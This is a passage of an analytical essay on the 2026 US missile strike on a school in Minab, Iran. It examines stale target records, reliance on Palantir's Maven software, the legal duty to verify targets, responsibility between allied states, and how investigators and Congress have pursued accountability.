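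Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources, consulting advisers on the civilian environment, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. One former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. This is more persuasive as an explanation of why nobody found the error in 2026 than of the false record itself, which dates from well before Hegseth took office.

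### Whether anyone vetted the target

Vetting, the optional review of the intelligence behind a target, might also have exposed the error. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command vetted targets before the operations against Iran, but this doesn't establish that anyone vetted the site in Minab. The list for the opening phase contained thousands of potential targets, and Reader Supported News says it is unclear whether anyone verified each one before the strikes.

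If Central Command left the site out of the vetting, the obvious reform is to make vetting compulsory, at least for old records and buildings in towns. If outside analysts vetted and approved the site, a compulsory review would have changed the outcome only if they had used newer evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintained the database and would probably be among the agencies consulted, so the organisation that held the error could have been asked to check it.

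### A target from American records

No reporting so far says that the target came from Israel, although the United States and Israel began the war together. The published accounts trace it from a long-standing classification in US databases to coordinates created at Central Command. Washington Post reporters spoke to people in both countries, and their story in The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes the strike to the US military and says the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

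There is also no sign of an informal route like the telephone calls near Kunduz or the urgent tip in Sana'a. According to the officials, the site went through the multi-stage process that all targets follow. Several people involved could have asked for a recent picture, but the official process gave each of them reason to think somebody else had already checked.

An Israeli contribution remains possible, because the Pentagon has not published the target's history. But nobody needs one to explain the strike.

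### Whether to blame the software

Crootof argues that blaming AI would be a mistake. In her view, the Pentagon used a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and had abandoned the practices meant to prevent such errors. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. People made such mistakes long before Maven, and the wrong label and the failure to correct it in 2019 both fit her argument. No account so far reports that a computer-vision model misclassified the school as a base.

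Crootof warns that AI produces bad results from bad data at "unprecedented speed and scale", and that a person in the loop may defer to the machine. One of her examples is doubtful. She says the crew of the USS Vincennes deferred to a system that had mislabelled the Iranian airliner, but Kahn and colleagues' account contradicts this. She wrote in April, before officials told Bloomberg about Central Command's reliance on Maven.

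That later testimony supports a different view, that the software can't be separated from the process around it. Maven now comes between the original intelligence and the later reviews. If people review less because they believe the software has done it for them, the software has affected the outcome even if it worked as designed. The officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with data gaps, haste and the staff cuts.

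Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". A spokesperson added that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but said users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises.

On the evidence so far, Palantir's denial may well be correct about its contract, but it doesn't answer the officials' complaint that some staff relied too much on the tool. Palantir might have been able to correct the staff's expectations of the tool, since it employs former senior officers, some of whom have high-level clearances and work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. Whether any of them knew what the staff expected is not public. After the strike, the company built a function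 that looks for flaws in the underlying intelligence, which shows that such a function was feasible but is not an admission of fault.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the missiles would have hit the school without Maven. The database would still have been wrong, and the IRGC's navy would still have been high on the target list. Planners working by hand in earlier wars also struck buildings on the basis of old records, including the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But without Maven, planners probably could not have prepared 1,000 targets for one day. With perhaps 100, they might have left out a minor naval site in Minab, or somebody might have had time to look at it. The published evidence can't settle this, but it suggests that the old record was the more basic cause and that Maven probably made it easier to act on the record without rechecking it.

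Language models have attracted more attention than the evidence justifies, since no public report shows that one of them proposed the school.

Some politicians place the blame higher up. In November the Republican congressman Thomas Massie cited the strike when he presented articles of impeachment against Hegseth, according to Mehr News Agency's *نماینده همحزب ترامپ*, an Iranian report based on the Associated Press. He argued that the fog of war could not excuse the strike because the military had had months to choose its targets. This argument is strong because the strike came on the first day of a war that Washington chose to start. Focus' *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Ukrainian outlet's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that a Pentagon official who took part in the inquiry said they had been confident in their intelligence, and that Minab had shown the danger of being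 too confident.

### What Central Command and Palantir changed

By September 2026 Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven platform. Few details are public, and most come from The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a short summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Targeting staff have more open-source information about civilian activity. Central Command has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

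These changes amount to independent verification only when they bring in evidence that does not come from the record under review.

| Reported change | When it would be independent | Chance of exposing the Minab error |
|---|---|---|
| Maven rereads the stored intelligence | When it finds a separate observation, such as the analyst's remarks of 2019 | Good if Maven can read the tool that held the remarks, poor otherwise |
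| Analysts use more open-source information | When the map or image does not derive from military records | Good, since the school operated openly |
| Staff refresh a target before approval | When they obtain a new picture and do more than reread the folder | Very good with a new picture |

The first change is the least certain to help. If Maven looks only for contradictions within a target folder, a false but consistent record will pass, and the warehouse's folder had no contradictions. The other two changes could be real improvements, depending on what they require staff to do. The summary does not specify whether a refreshed target must have a new picture, how recent that picture must be, or whether the person who examines it sees the old label first.

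The type of warning also matters, because commanders reportedly dismissed warnings before the war. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets have records more than ten years old, and that 20 of those records are wrong. An alert based on age alone would appear on all 600, but only one in 30 of those records would be wrong, and a busy commander might soon stop reading it. A more specific alert, such as "public map shows a school at this address", might appear on only 15 targets, ten of which have wrong records. An analyst could examine all 15 in a day, and commanders would find the alert much harder to ignore. It would still miss the other ten wrong records, so it would be a poor replacement for new pictures.

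Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. If it had flagged the Minab site and a planner had removed the site from the target list, the database would still have listed it as an IRGC facility until someone at the Defense Intelligence Agency changed the entry. The next planner, and any other system or ally that received the record, would have received the same error. In 2019 an analyst recorded a correct observation in one system while the error remained in another, and the same could happen with a warning in Maven. Commanders never saw the analyst's remark, however, so a warning that at least appeared in the software where planners build their lists would be a considerable improvement.

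Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not remove targets by itself, so a warning works only if a person acts on it. Central Command could require an analyst to answer each serious warning with new evidence before approval, and send every confirmed error to the Defense Intelligence Agency for correction. A commander could still strike without an answer, but would have to sign for that decision. No such rule appears in the public accounts.

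No one has published how well the new checks perform, either. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the checks had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but the account doesn't include how many they caught or what the software missed. Palantir also has a commercial interest in how well the checks perform. By November it was making civilian protection part of its sales message, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington.

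It is hard to judge the changes from later strikes. On 1 September an explosion killed five civilians at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Washington Post reported that US Navy aircraft had attacked a nearby communications complex and that one weapon missed its target. If so, the explosion could have happened even if the target was correct and every new check worked.

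A better test would use the target list as it stood on 27 February. Independent examiners could use new pictures and local records to identify the wrong entries, then run the current version of Maven on the old data and count how many of those errors it flagged. They should leave out the school in Minab, because the developers already know that entry was wrong.

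## The legal duty to verify, and how it applies between partners

The United States already had a legal duty to verify targets at the time of the Minab strike. The checks that Central Command added to Maven afterwards are only policy, which a later commander could drop. The standard wording of the legal duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians, choose weapons and methods that reduce the harm to them, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

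Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis of the Minab strike, stresses that last phrase because it requires attackers to assess what an object is now. The warehouse in the port town was a military objective while the army kept shells in it, but it stopped being one when the flour merchant moved in, even though the database still listed it as an ammunition store.

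### What counts as feasible

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it stated that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Many other states use a similar definition. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by the legal scholar Natali Gbele, says that what is feasible depends on the available information, the time for checking and the technical means. A patrol under fire may only be able to read out coordinates over the radio, while a staff with weeks to prepare an attack on a building can usually order a new picture of it.

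Minab was much closer to the second situation. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile "everything feasible" with target data that was years out of date, when the site was fixed and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. Gbele cites law professor Marko Milanovic's point that journalists identified the school from open sources, so military staff could presumably have done the same.

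The journalists knew which building to look at, while Central Command's staff had more than 1,000 targets. But if looking up one address on a public map takes a minute, one analyst could look up 1,000 in about 17 hours. The number of targets is a poor excuse for skipping that check, although it may be a good reason for not studying every building in depth. A map that shows nothing at an address would not be enough to clear the target for attack.

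Commanders have some discretion. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. Gbele cites its view that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and make sure that forces use the available technical means to identify targets. The committee also thought that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. Central Command could argue that nearly all its targets on the first day were what its records said they were. That argument would be much stronger if staff had checked the school and made an error than if nobody had checked it.

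It is less clear whether an attacker can rely on a shortage of time that it created itself. Unlike a patrol that is ambushed, the United States chose the date the war began and how many targets to hit that day. If feasibility depends only on the hours left after the order, a government can reduce its duty by ordering a bigger attack at shorter notice. It makes more sense to also count the months before the order, at least for buildings, but no court has settled the point.

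### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law therefore governs the Minab strike. Its rules bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Just Security takes the usual view that both the duty to verify and the definition of a military objective are customary.

States disagree more about what attackers must do when in doubt. Article 52(3) requires them to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not being used for military action. The United States rejected this presumption in its reservation to NATO's doctrine, and the Defense Department took the same position in its Law of War Manual. The department revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless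 the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

The revision brought the United States much closer to its allies, but the two rules can still lead to different results. Suppose a planner has the 2019 record of the warehouse and a new picture of unfamiliar lorries. The planner could argue that the American presumption no longer applies because the record "indicates" an ammunition store. An officer from a country that has joined the Protocol might see the lorries as a reason for doubt, but would still have to decide whether a building with a military history is "normally" civilian.

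Neither presumption helps if a false record leaves nobody in doubt, even when the building is a school with children inside. The duty to verify matters more here than either presumption because it applies before anyone suspects a mistake.

### When a mistake is lawful

In the autumn of 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic retreated through Finnmark, in northern Norway, and ordered his troops to destroy the houses there. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they didn't. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948 because it found he could honestly have concluded, from the situation as it appeared to him, that the destruction was necessary. Lawyers still use his case to argue that courts should judge a commander on the information available at the time, not on what came out later.

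This sensibly protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it assumes that they considered the possibilities open to them. Rendulic could not easily have found out the Soviet army's plans, whereas a planner with an old photograph can order a new one. The word "verify" also implies doing something to find out, which a planner who only reads the existing file has not done. Britain's statement on the Protocol refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to commanders, which is wider than the information they already have.

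So most of the disagreement is about how far a commander must look. The remark that an American analyst reportedly made about the school in 2019 is a hard example. The United States had the remark, but in a tool with no link to the target database. A commander in 2026 might reasonably not have known it existed, which would matter in any prosecution of that commander. Not knowing is a much weaker excuse for the United States as a state, because it built both systems and left them unconnected.

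Just Security separates two possible violations by the state. If the school was a civilian object, an attack directed at it was on its face a breach of distinction, the rule that forces may attack only military objectives. If officers failed to take reasonable steps to verify what the building was, the state breached the duty of precaution, whether or not the building was a school. Under the duty of precaution, a planner who bombs the warehouse based on the 2019 record, without checking, breaks the law even if the warehouse still holds ammunition.

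Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses the first violation. On the strict view, the target must actually be military, so the state is responsible for hitting the flour merchant even if its officers did everything they could. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military is enough. The American view is fairer to careful officers but less fair to the merchant's family, whose loss is the same however careful the officers were. The difference would probably not decide the Minab case, because a belief based on an unchecked record of a fixed site, years out of date, is hard to call reasonable.

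Just Security also raises the duty to suspend an attack. It describes three hits, and says the principal reportedly called parents to collect their children after the first. If there was time for those calls, there might also have been time to stop the later missiles. But the teacher quoted by Airwars said the first two hits were less than a minute apart, which would leave almost no time to assess the first. Planners who send two missiles at one building in quick succession therefore have to check the target before launch.

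### Negligence, recklessness and intent

Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime. A state can owe reparation for a strike even if no individual committed a crime by ordering it. Whether someone committed a crime depends largely on what the people involved knew and intended.

A negligent planner doesn't notice that the warehouse's record is from 2019, although a careful planner would. A reckless planner realises there is a substantial risk that the building is now civilian and attacks it anyway. A planner who attacks with intent knows that the warehouse holds flour and wants to destroy it.

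| State of mind | Rome Statute crime of intentionally attacking a civilian object | War crime under customary law | Dereliction of duty under US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No | No | Yes |
| Recklessness | Probably not | Yes, on the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. Just Security concludes that an error caused by stale database entries falls well short of that standard if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a broader standard in trials for wilful attacks on civilians, holding that "wilful" included recklessness but not mere negligence.

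Superiors can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes. According to Just Security, a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but for military commanders it is enough that they should have known. Even under this lower standard, a prosecutor would have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime under the Statute, which would require showing that someone knowingly attacked the school.

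Just Security considers Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice a more realistic basis for prosecuting American officers. It covers dereliction of duty, and a prosecutor has to show only that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to carry it out. Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel, so a court-martial could not try a civilian analyst, or a defence secretary who cut the civilian-harm teams, if the failure was theirs. Prosecutors would also have to connect the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when many people had reviewed the building.

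### The UN mission's findings on Minab and Lamerd

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published a report on the war and on Iran's treatment of protesters. The mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February, on the school in Minab and a sports complex in Lamerd.

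"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court applies. The mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs, videos and expert advice, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information, so it had no American account of how planners chose the targets. The mission investigates but does not judge. Its findings do not bind states, but national or international courts may use them as evidence.

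The mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the site in Minab was a military objective, as quoted in The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War*. The mission cited the school's murals, signs and play areas, which were publicly visible before the strike. It concluded from the repeated hits that the building was the intended point of impact.

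The mission went further than most earlier legal commentary, saying that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* describes this as a finding of intent to strike a civilian target, but the passages it quotes don't include that finding, and planners can intend to hit a building without knowing that it is a school.

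Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*, published in March, had set a higher threshold for recklessness. It said that failing to identify the school would indicate gross negligence, while knowing about the school and attacking without precautions would be reckless and should be investigated as a war crime. On that view, recklessness requires knowledge of the school, whereas the mission required only awareness of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The mission's test is closer to the usual legal definition, but the mission still needed evidence that somebody was aware of the risk.

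The press has quoted little evidence on this point. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* reports that the mission pointed to public statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth, who had promised to dispense with "stupid rules of engagement". Such statements show an attitude to civilian protection, but not what anyone knew about one building in Minab. CNN's report that senior commanders set aside alerts about old data is more relevant, if true.

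Even a commander who knew that the data was old might not have known of a substantial risk at this school. Suppose that 2% of the records for 1,000 targets are wrong. The commander can be practically certain that some of the strikes will hit civilian objects, but each target has a 98% chance of being military. A court might not call a 2% risk substantial if it looked at each attack separately, but it would find it much easier to call the decision reckless if it looked at the whole list, because the commander would be expecting about 20 wrong strikes.

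The mission also attributed awareness to "the US", whereas a war crimes trial judges an individual. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 did not order the strike, and the officers who ordered it may never have seen the analyst's remark. A state can be responsible for what its officials collectively knew, but a prosecutor can't convict anyone by combining one person's knowledge with another's decision. Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

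In Lamerd the main issue was the weapon. The mission concluded that the United States had used the Precision Strike Missile, a new weapon that scatters tungsten pellets over a wide area. Common Dreams and Truthout report that the strike killed 22 civilians, while CNA counts 22 killed and injured together. The mission held that the strike was indiscriminate "irrespective of the intended target", because nobody could aim the missile at a specific military objective or limit its effects on civilians as the law requires. The argument about effects is stronger, since the missile is guided but its pellets are not. Verifying the target would not have resolved this objection, because attacking even a correctly identified military building would have required a different weapon if homes and a sports hall surrounded it.

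Central Command had said in March that US forces launched no strikes into the city of Lamerd that day. The mission based its attribution largely on the damage, including the pellets' distinctive marks, and on the fact that only the United States had such missiles in this war.

After the report came out, the Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's work and said its own investigation was continuing. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, which may well be true but does not address the mission's accusation of recklessness.

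### Whether a recommendation can count as verification

Gbele, whose article is mainly about software, argues that once a military uses a decision-support system to choose targets, the duty to verify covers the system as well as the target. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on the Protocol, commanders should already judge how reliable their intelligence is, even when it comes from specialists. If software selects and filters that intelligence, commanders also need to know how reliable the software is. Having a human make the decision is not enough if the information behind it came from an opaque or poorly tested system.

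The Protocol separately requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before adopting them. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers decision-support software, but Gbele's argument doesn't depend on the answer. Even if a review found Maven generally acceptable, Article 57 would still apply to every attack, including one based on a seven-year-old record.

There is also a good argument for letting commanders rely on AI to verify targets. Commanders have long relied on radar, satellites and other people's reports, and Article 57 does not require a human to do the checking. The United States argued in a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons that such technology could reduce civilian casualties, partly by making commanders more aware of civilians nearby. If a tested program finds 45 of every 50 buildings that have changed use, and tired analysts find 30, a commander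 who relies on the analysts instead will hit more civilian buildings. Requiring officers to understand in detail how a program works could also rule out useful tools, and nobody understands an experienced analyst's judgement in that much detail either.

These two positions are largely compatible. A commander could reasonably count a system's output as verification if the system had examined evidence other than the record being checked and had been tested on that kind of question in similar conditions. A program that compares a picture from January with one from 2019 and reports a new playground would qualify if its error rate was known and low. A recommendation that repeats the database's label would not qualify, however accurately the program recognises trucks. The commander also has to be able to tell which kind of output the system is showing. Maven's error rates are not public, so outsiders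 can't judge whether Central Command had good reason to rely on it.

Better software can also increase what the law requires. If a system can compare every target with public maps in a few minutes, the comparison has become feasible, and a commander who skips it will find that hard to justify. After the Minab strike, Palantir built its function for finding flaws in the underlying intelligence, so the function does not prove that planners could have used one in February. Planners today would have a much weaker excuse for not using it.

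### When one state helps another

So far, one country's forces have kept the target record, been responsible for checking it, and fired the missile. In a coalition, different countries may handle these tasks, and each country has its own legal duties.

The main rule on complicity between states is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice said in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if the assisting state knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential. Providing coordinates for a strike would almost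 certainly be a significant contribution.

Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must have intended its help to facilitate the wrongful conduct. This added requirement matters greatly for a country that shares intelligence. Suppose Britain knows that a partner will use its report to attack a boat unlawfully, but shares it only because it wants the drugs stopped. Britain could then deny that it intended to help with an unlawful attack. Harriet Moynihan proposed a middle position in *Aiding and Assisting* (2016), a paper for Chatham House, under which a state that is virtually certain its partner will use the help unlawfully can be treated as intending that result. This seems the best reading, because otherwise a government could avoid responsibility for a result it knew would happen by saying it didn't want it.

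Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions is broader and more disputed. It commits states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. The ICRC interprets this as forbidding help to a partner when past behaviour or other facts make violations foreseeable, and as requiring states to do what they reasonably can to prevent violations. The United States denies that it has such a legal duty regarding its partners' conduct, and says it promotes compliance as a matter of policy.

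The Conventions also contain few rules on choosing targets. Article 1 of the Protocol repeats the promise for states that joined it, so Britain and the Netherlands have clearly undertaken to ensure respect for Article 57, while the United States has not.

### The state that passes on an unchecked target

Suppose the large ally sends the small ally its 2019 record of the warehouse, and the small ally's aircraft destroy the building. If the large ally's analysts sincerely believed the record, Article 16 probably doesn't apply, because they did not know that the target was civilian, and careless sharing does not amount to complicity under that article.

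The small ally's failure to verify may be a wrongful act, as well as its attack on a flour store. If the large ally knows that the small ally bombs the targets it receives without checking them, it arguably knows the circumstances that make the next strike unlawful, even if it does not know what is in the building. This argument has not been tested in court, and a government would reply that it expected its partner to obey the law. That reply becomes less convincing with each unchecked strike. Under the ICRC's reading of common Article 1, such a pattern would already oblige the large ally to attach conditions to its reports or stop sending them.

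The large ally may also be directly responsible, because Article 57 covers everyone who plans an attack as well as those who carry it out. An officer at a joint headquarters who nominates the building, supplies the coordinates and helps to choose the weapon is very likely planning an attack, while an analyst who puts a general report about the port town into a shared archive is not. The officer's country then has its own duty to verify, and keeps that duty even if another country's pilots fly the mission.

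Direct responsibility is especially important if a supplier lies. Suppose the large ally knows that the warehouse holds flour but reports ammunition, and the small ally checks as well as it can and is deceived. If honest mistakes are lawful, the small ally has committed no wrongful act, so the large ally cannot be responsible under Article 16 for assisting one. It would still be responsible for its own part in planning an attack on a building it knew was civilian.

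### The state that strikes

The small ally can't transfer its duty to verify to the country that supplied the record. It may give weight to a partner's report, as it would to a report from its own services, and a partner that has been reliable and has many satellites deserves considerable trust. But the ally must still do what it feasibly can to verify the target. Even if it has no satellite, it can ask when the last picture was taken, ask for a new one, and have its own aircraft look at the target before they attack.

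A partner's willingness to disclose information affects this duty. If the large ally refuses to give the date of the picture, the better view is that the small ally is left in doubt, and a country in doubt about an apparently civilian building must hold back unless it can resolve the doubt in another way. The partner's secrecy rules do not prevent it from declining the strike. The small ally could argue that further checking was not feasible, but accepting that argument would reward it for joining a coalition in which it sees very little. Germany's prosecutor accepted that, after seven calls to one informant, the colonel near Kunduz had no reason to expect civilians, so officials can be generous about how much checking is enough, particularly when they are deciding whether to prosecute.

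A state may be responsible for relying on wrong information even when its officers are not. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign thought that the crew who bombed the Chinese embassy were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials of another agency had given them wrong information. A Dutch pilot or commander who relied on American intelligence would have at least as good a defence. But the embassy decision was about individuals, and it would not excuse a state that had sent officers to a coalition headquarters without the means to assess what they were told. The Netherlands' argument that its forces could not have known the Hawija bombing would hit civilians therefore depends partly on whether the country should have put itself in a position to know.

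If both states break the law, both can be responsible for the same strike. The victims may claim from either, but can't recover more than their total loss. But the large ally may have honestly believed its record, and the small ally may have reasonably believed the large ally. In that case, if Article 16 requires knowledge and reasonable mistakes are lawful, the flour merchant's family might have no legal claim against either country, even though one of them could have discovered the truth by taking a single new picture. The allies could prevent this by agreeing in writing before the campaign which country must take the picture.

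## Finding out who was responsible after a strike

The flour merchant's family can't bring a claim against anybody until they know who decided to strike the warehouse, what information and software shaped that decision, and who has to answer for it. Investigators may find only part of this. For example, they may have the commander's signature on the approval but no evidence of whether Maven proposed the building. They may also find out everything and keep it secret.

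### A death in Iraq and two official answers

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces began strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), based on a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had helped choose the target.

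In the month of the strikes, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. In 2025 the Pentagon quietly admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. Taken together, the two statements appeared to be the first official acknowledgment by any military that it had killed a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

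A Central Command spokesperson first told the reporters that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer greatly weakens the first. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, and none of them examined the technology used to choose the target. An investigation with the same gap would find no indication of AI even if it had been used.

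The case for AI involvement is also incomplete. Moore was speaking about the operation as a whole, so Maven may have had no part in this strike. Even if Maven proposed the target, it may have identified the car correctly, and al-Rawi may have died only because he was standing too close. Any mistake would then have been in the estimate of harm to bystanders.

In January 2025 the family received a letter of condolence from the Air Force's chief of staff, whose post is outside the chain of command for operations. The letter did not explain the strike or mention how anyone would be held to account. Al-Rawi's brother says the US military paid them nothing. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered the equivalent of £141 towards repairs to their house.

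### What a usable record would hold

With a short record made at the time, Central Command could have answered the reporters in minutes. The table shows what such a record might contain for the warehouse.

| Entry | What it might contain for the warehouse | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and their dates | One satellite picture from 2019, nothing later | Whether anybody had fresh evidence |
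| Software | The versions of Maven and its language model, and which alerts were on | Whether a known fault affected the recommendation |
| What the operator saw | A saved copy of the screen, with the label but no date | Whether the operator could have noticed the record's age |
| Approval | The names of the analyst and the commander, and how long each had the folder open | Who decided, and how much time they spent |
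| Objections | An analyst's remark about flour lorries, and the reply | Whether somebody overrode a doubt |

The copy of the screen could settle disputes that the data alone can't. In the Minab case, for example, it would show whether the planners who built the target list saw any warning about old data. The log also has to keep the software's original output. A language model may word a summary differently each time, and the Pentagon has changed models, so running the current system on the old data may not reproduce what the planner read.

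The records would take up little storage. If each took 5 megabytes, records for the Iran campaign's 13,000 targets would need 65 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Software could fill in most of the entries automatically, and staff would have to type only the objections and replies.

In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure would help an investigator only if it stayed attached when someone copied the product into a target folder.

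Officers who know that their actions are logged may try to make the record look good for a later investigation. An analyst could leave a folder open for ten minutes while doing something else, so that it appears to have been read, and a cautious analyst could object to everything to avoid blame. The log would also contain secrets about sources, so the public could not see all of it. An investigator with the right clearance could read the log and publish the conclusions, as long as the command responsible for the strike could not alter or withhold the log.

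### The review that nobody ordered

After the Minab strike, Central Command did control the evidence. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN in July 2026 that staff had finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told CNN that this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but that it had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it.

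A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation announced in March was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the two could not run at the same time because the incident needed investigators from outside Central Command and any agency with a role in the strike. But one of the sources said both could have gone ahead.

The official's point about independence is sound, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's analysts would have been examining their own agency's mistake. But the third stage would not have decided who was at fault, and analysts from another agency could have studied the imagery. Parallel reviews are possible, since the US Air Force already runs two inquiries after serious aircraft accidents, one to prevent another crash and one for legal purposes.

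The sources also suggested that nobody ordered the review because Pentagon leaders didn't want a repeat of 2025. That year, a third-stage assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The assessment leaked, the White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. This motive is plausible, but the sources are anonymous and their account doesn't prove it.

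Central Command also let only a few officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike. Restricting access can protect an investigation, because witnesses may change their stories if they read each other's. But other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran, and Central Command could have sent them a one-page warning about old records without sharing any testimony.

### What Congress has asked for

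Central Command received the findings in April, and the official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years. On 24 July the Democratic senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how analysts formally report concerns about a target, what happens after they do, and who still had to approve the report on Minab. He asked for answers by 14 August. The first two questions are particularly useful because the Pentagon could answer them without revealing anything about a target. In October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers were still pressing Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran.

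The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a clause in the House of Representatives' defence bill that would give its armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion. This leaves a loophole, because the 30 days would not start until the Pentagon declared the investigation finished. The Pentagon calls it ongoing, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months. A fixed date would work better. The Senate's draft would also seek to compel the release of the report, and of reports on other cases of civilian harm.

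The report still appears to be unpublished after the 3 November elections, in which Democrats won both houses. They will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, wants more public testimony from senior officials and a revived subcommittee for investigations. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops* cites a CBS report that Democrats intend to investigate the handling of the war. As the majority, they will be able to issue subpoenas, which carry more legal force than letters.

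None of this has yet helped the families in Minab. The journalist Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News said in an NPR interview from 5 October that the United States had announced no compensation (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026).

### Five parties with an excuse

Even with a complete record, the parties could still dispute who was responsible for a strike like the one on the warehouse, because several of them contribute to it and each can blame another. The agency that kept the database did not propose the attack. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. The analyst had only a few minutes and was working from a folder that looked complete. The commander relied on the analyst, and the ally whose aircraft dropped the bomb relied on the commander's country.

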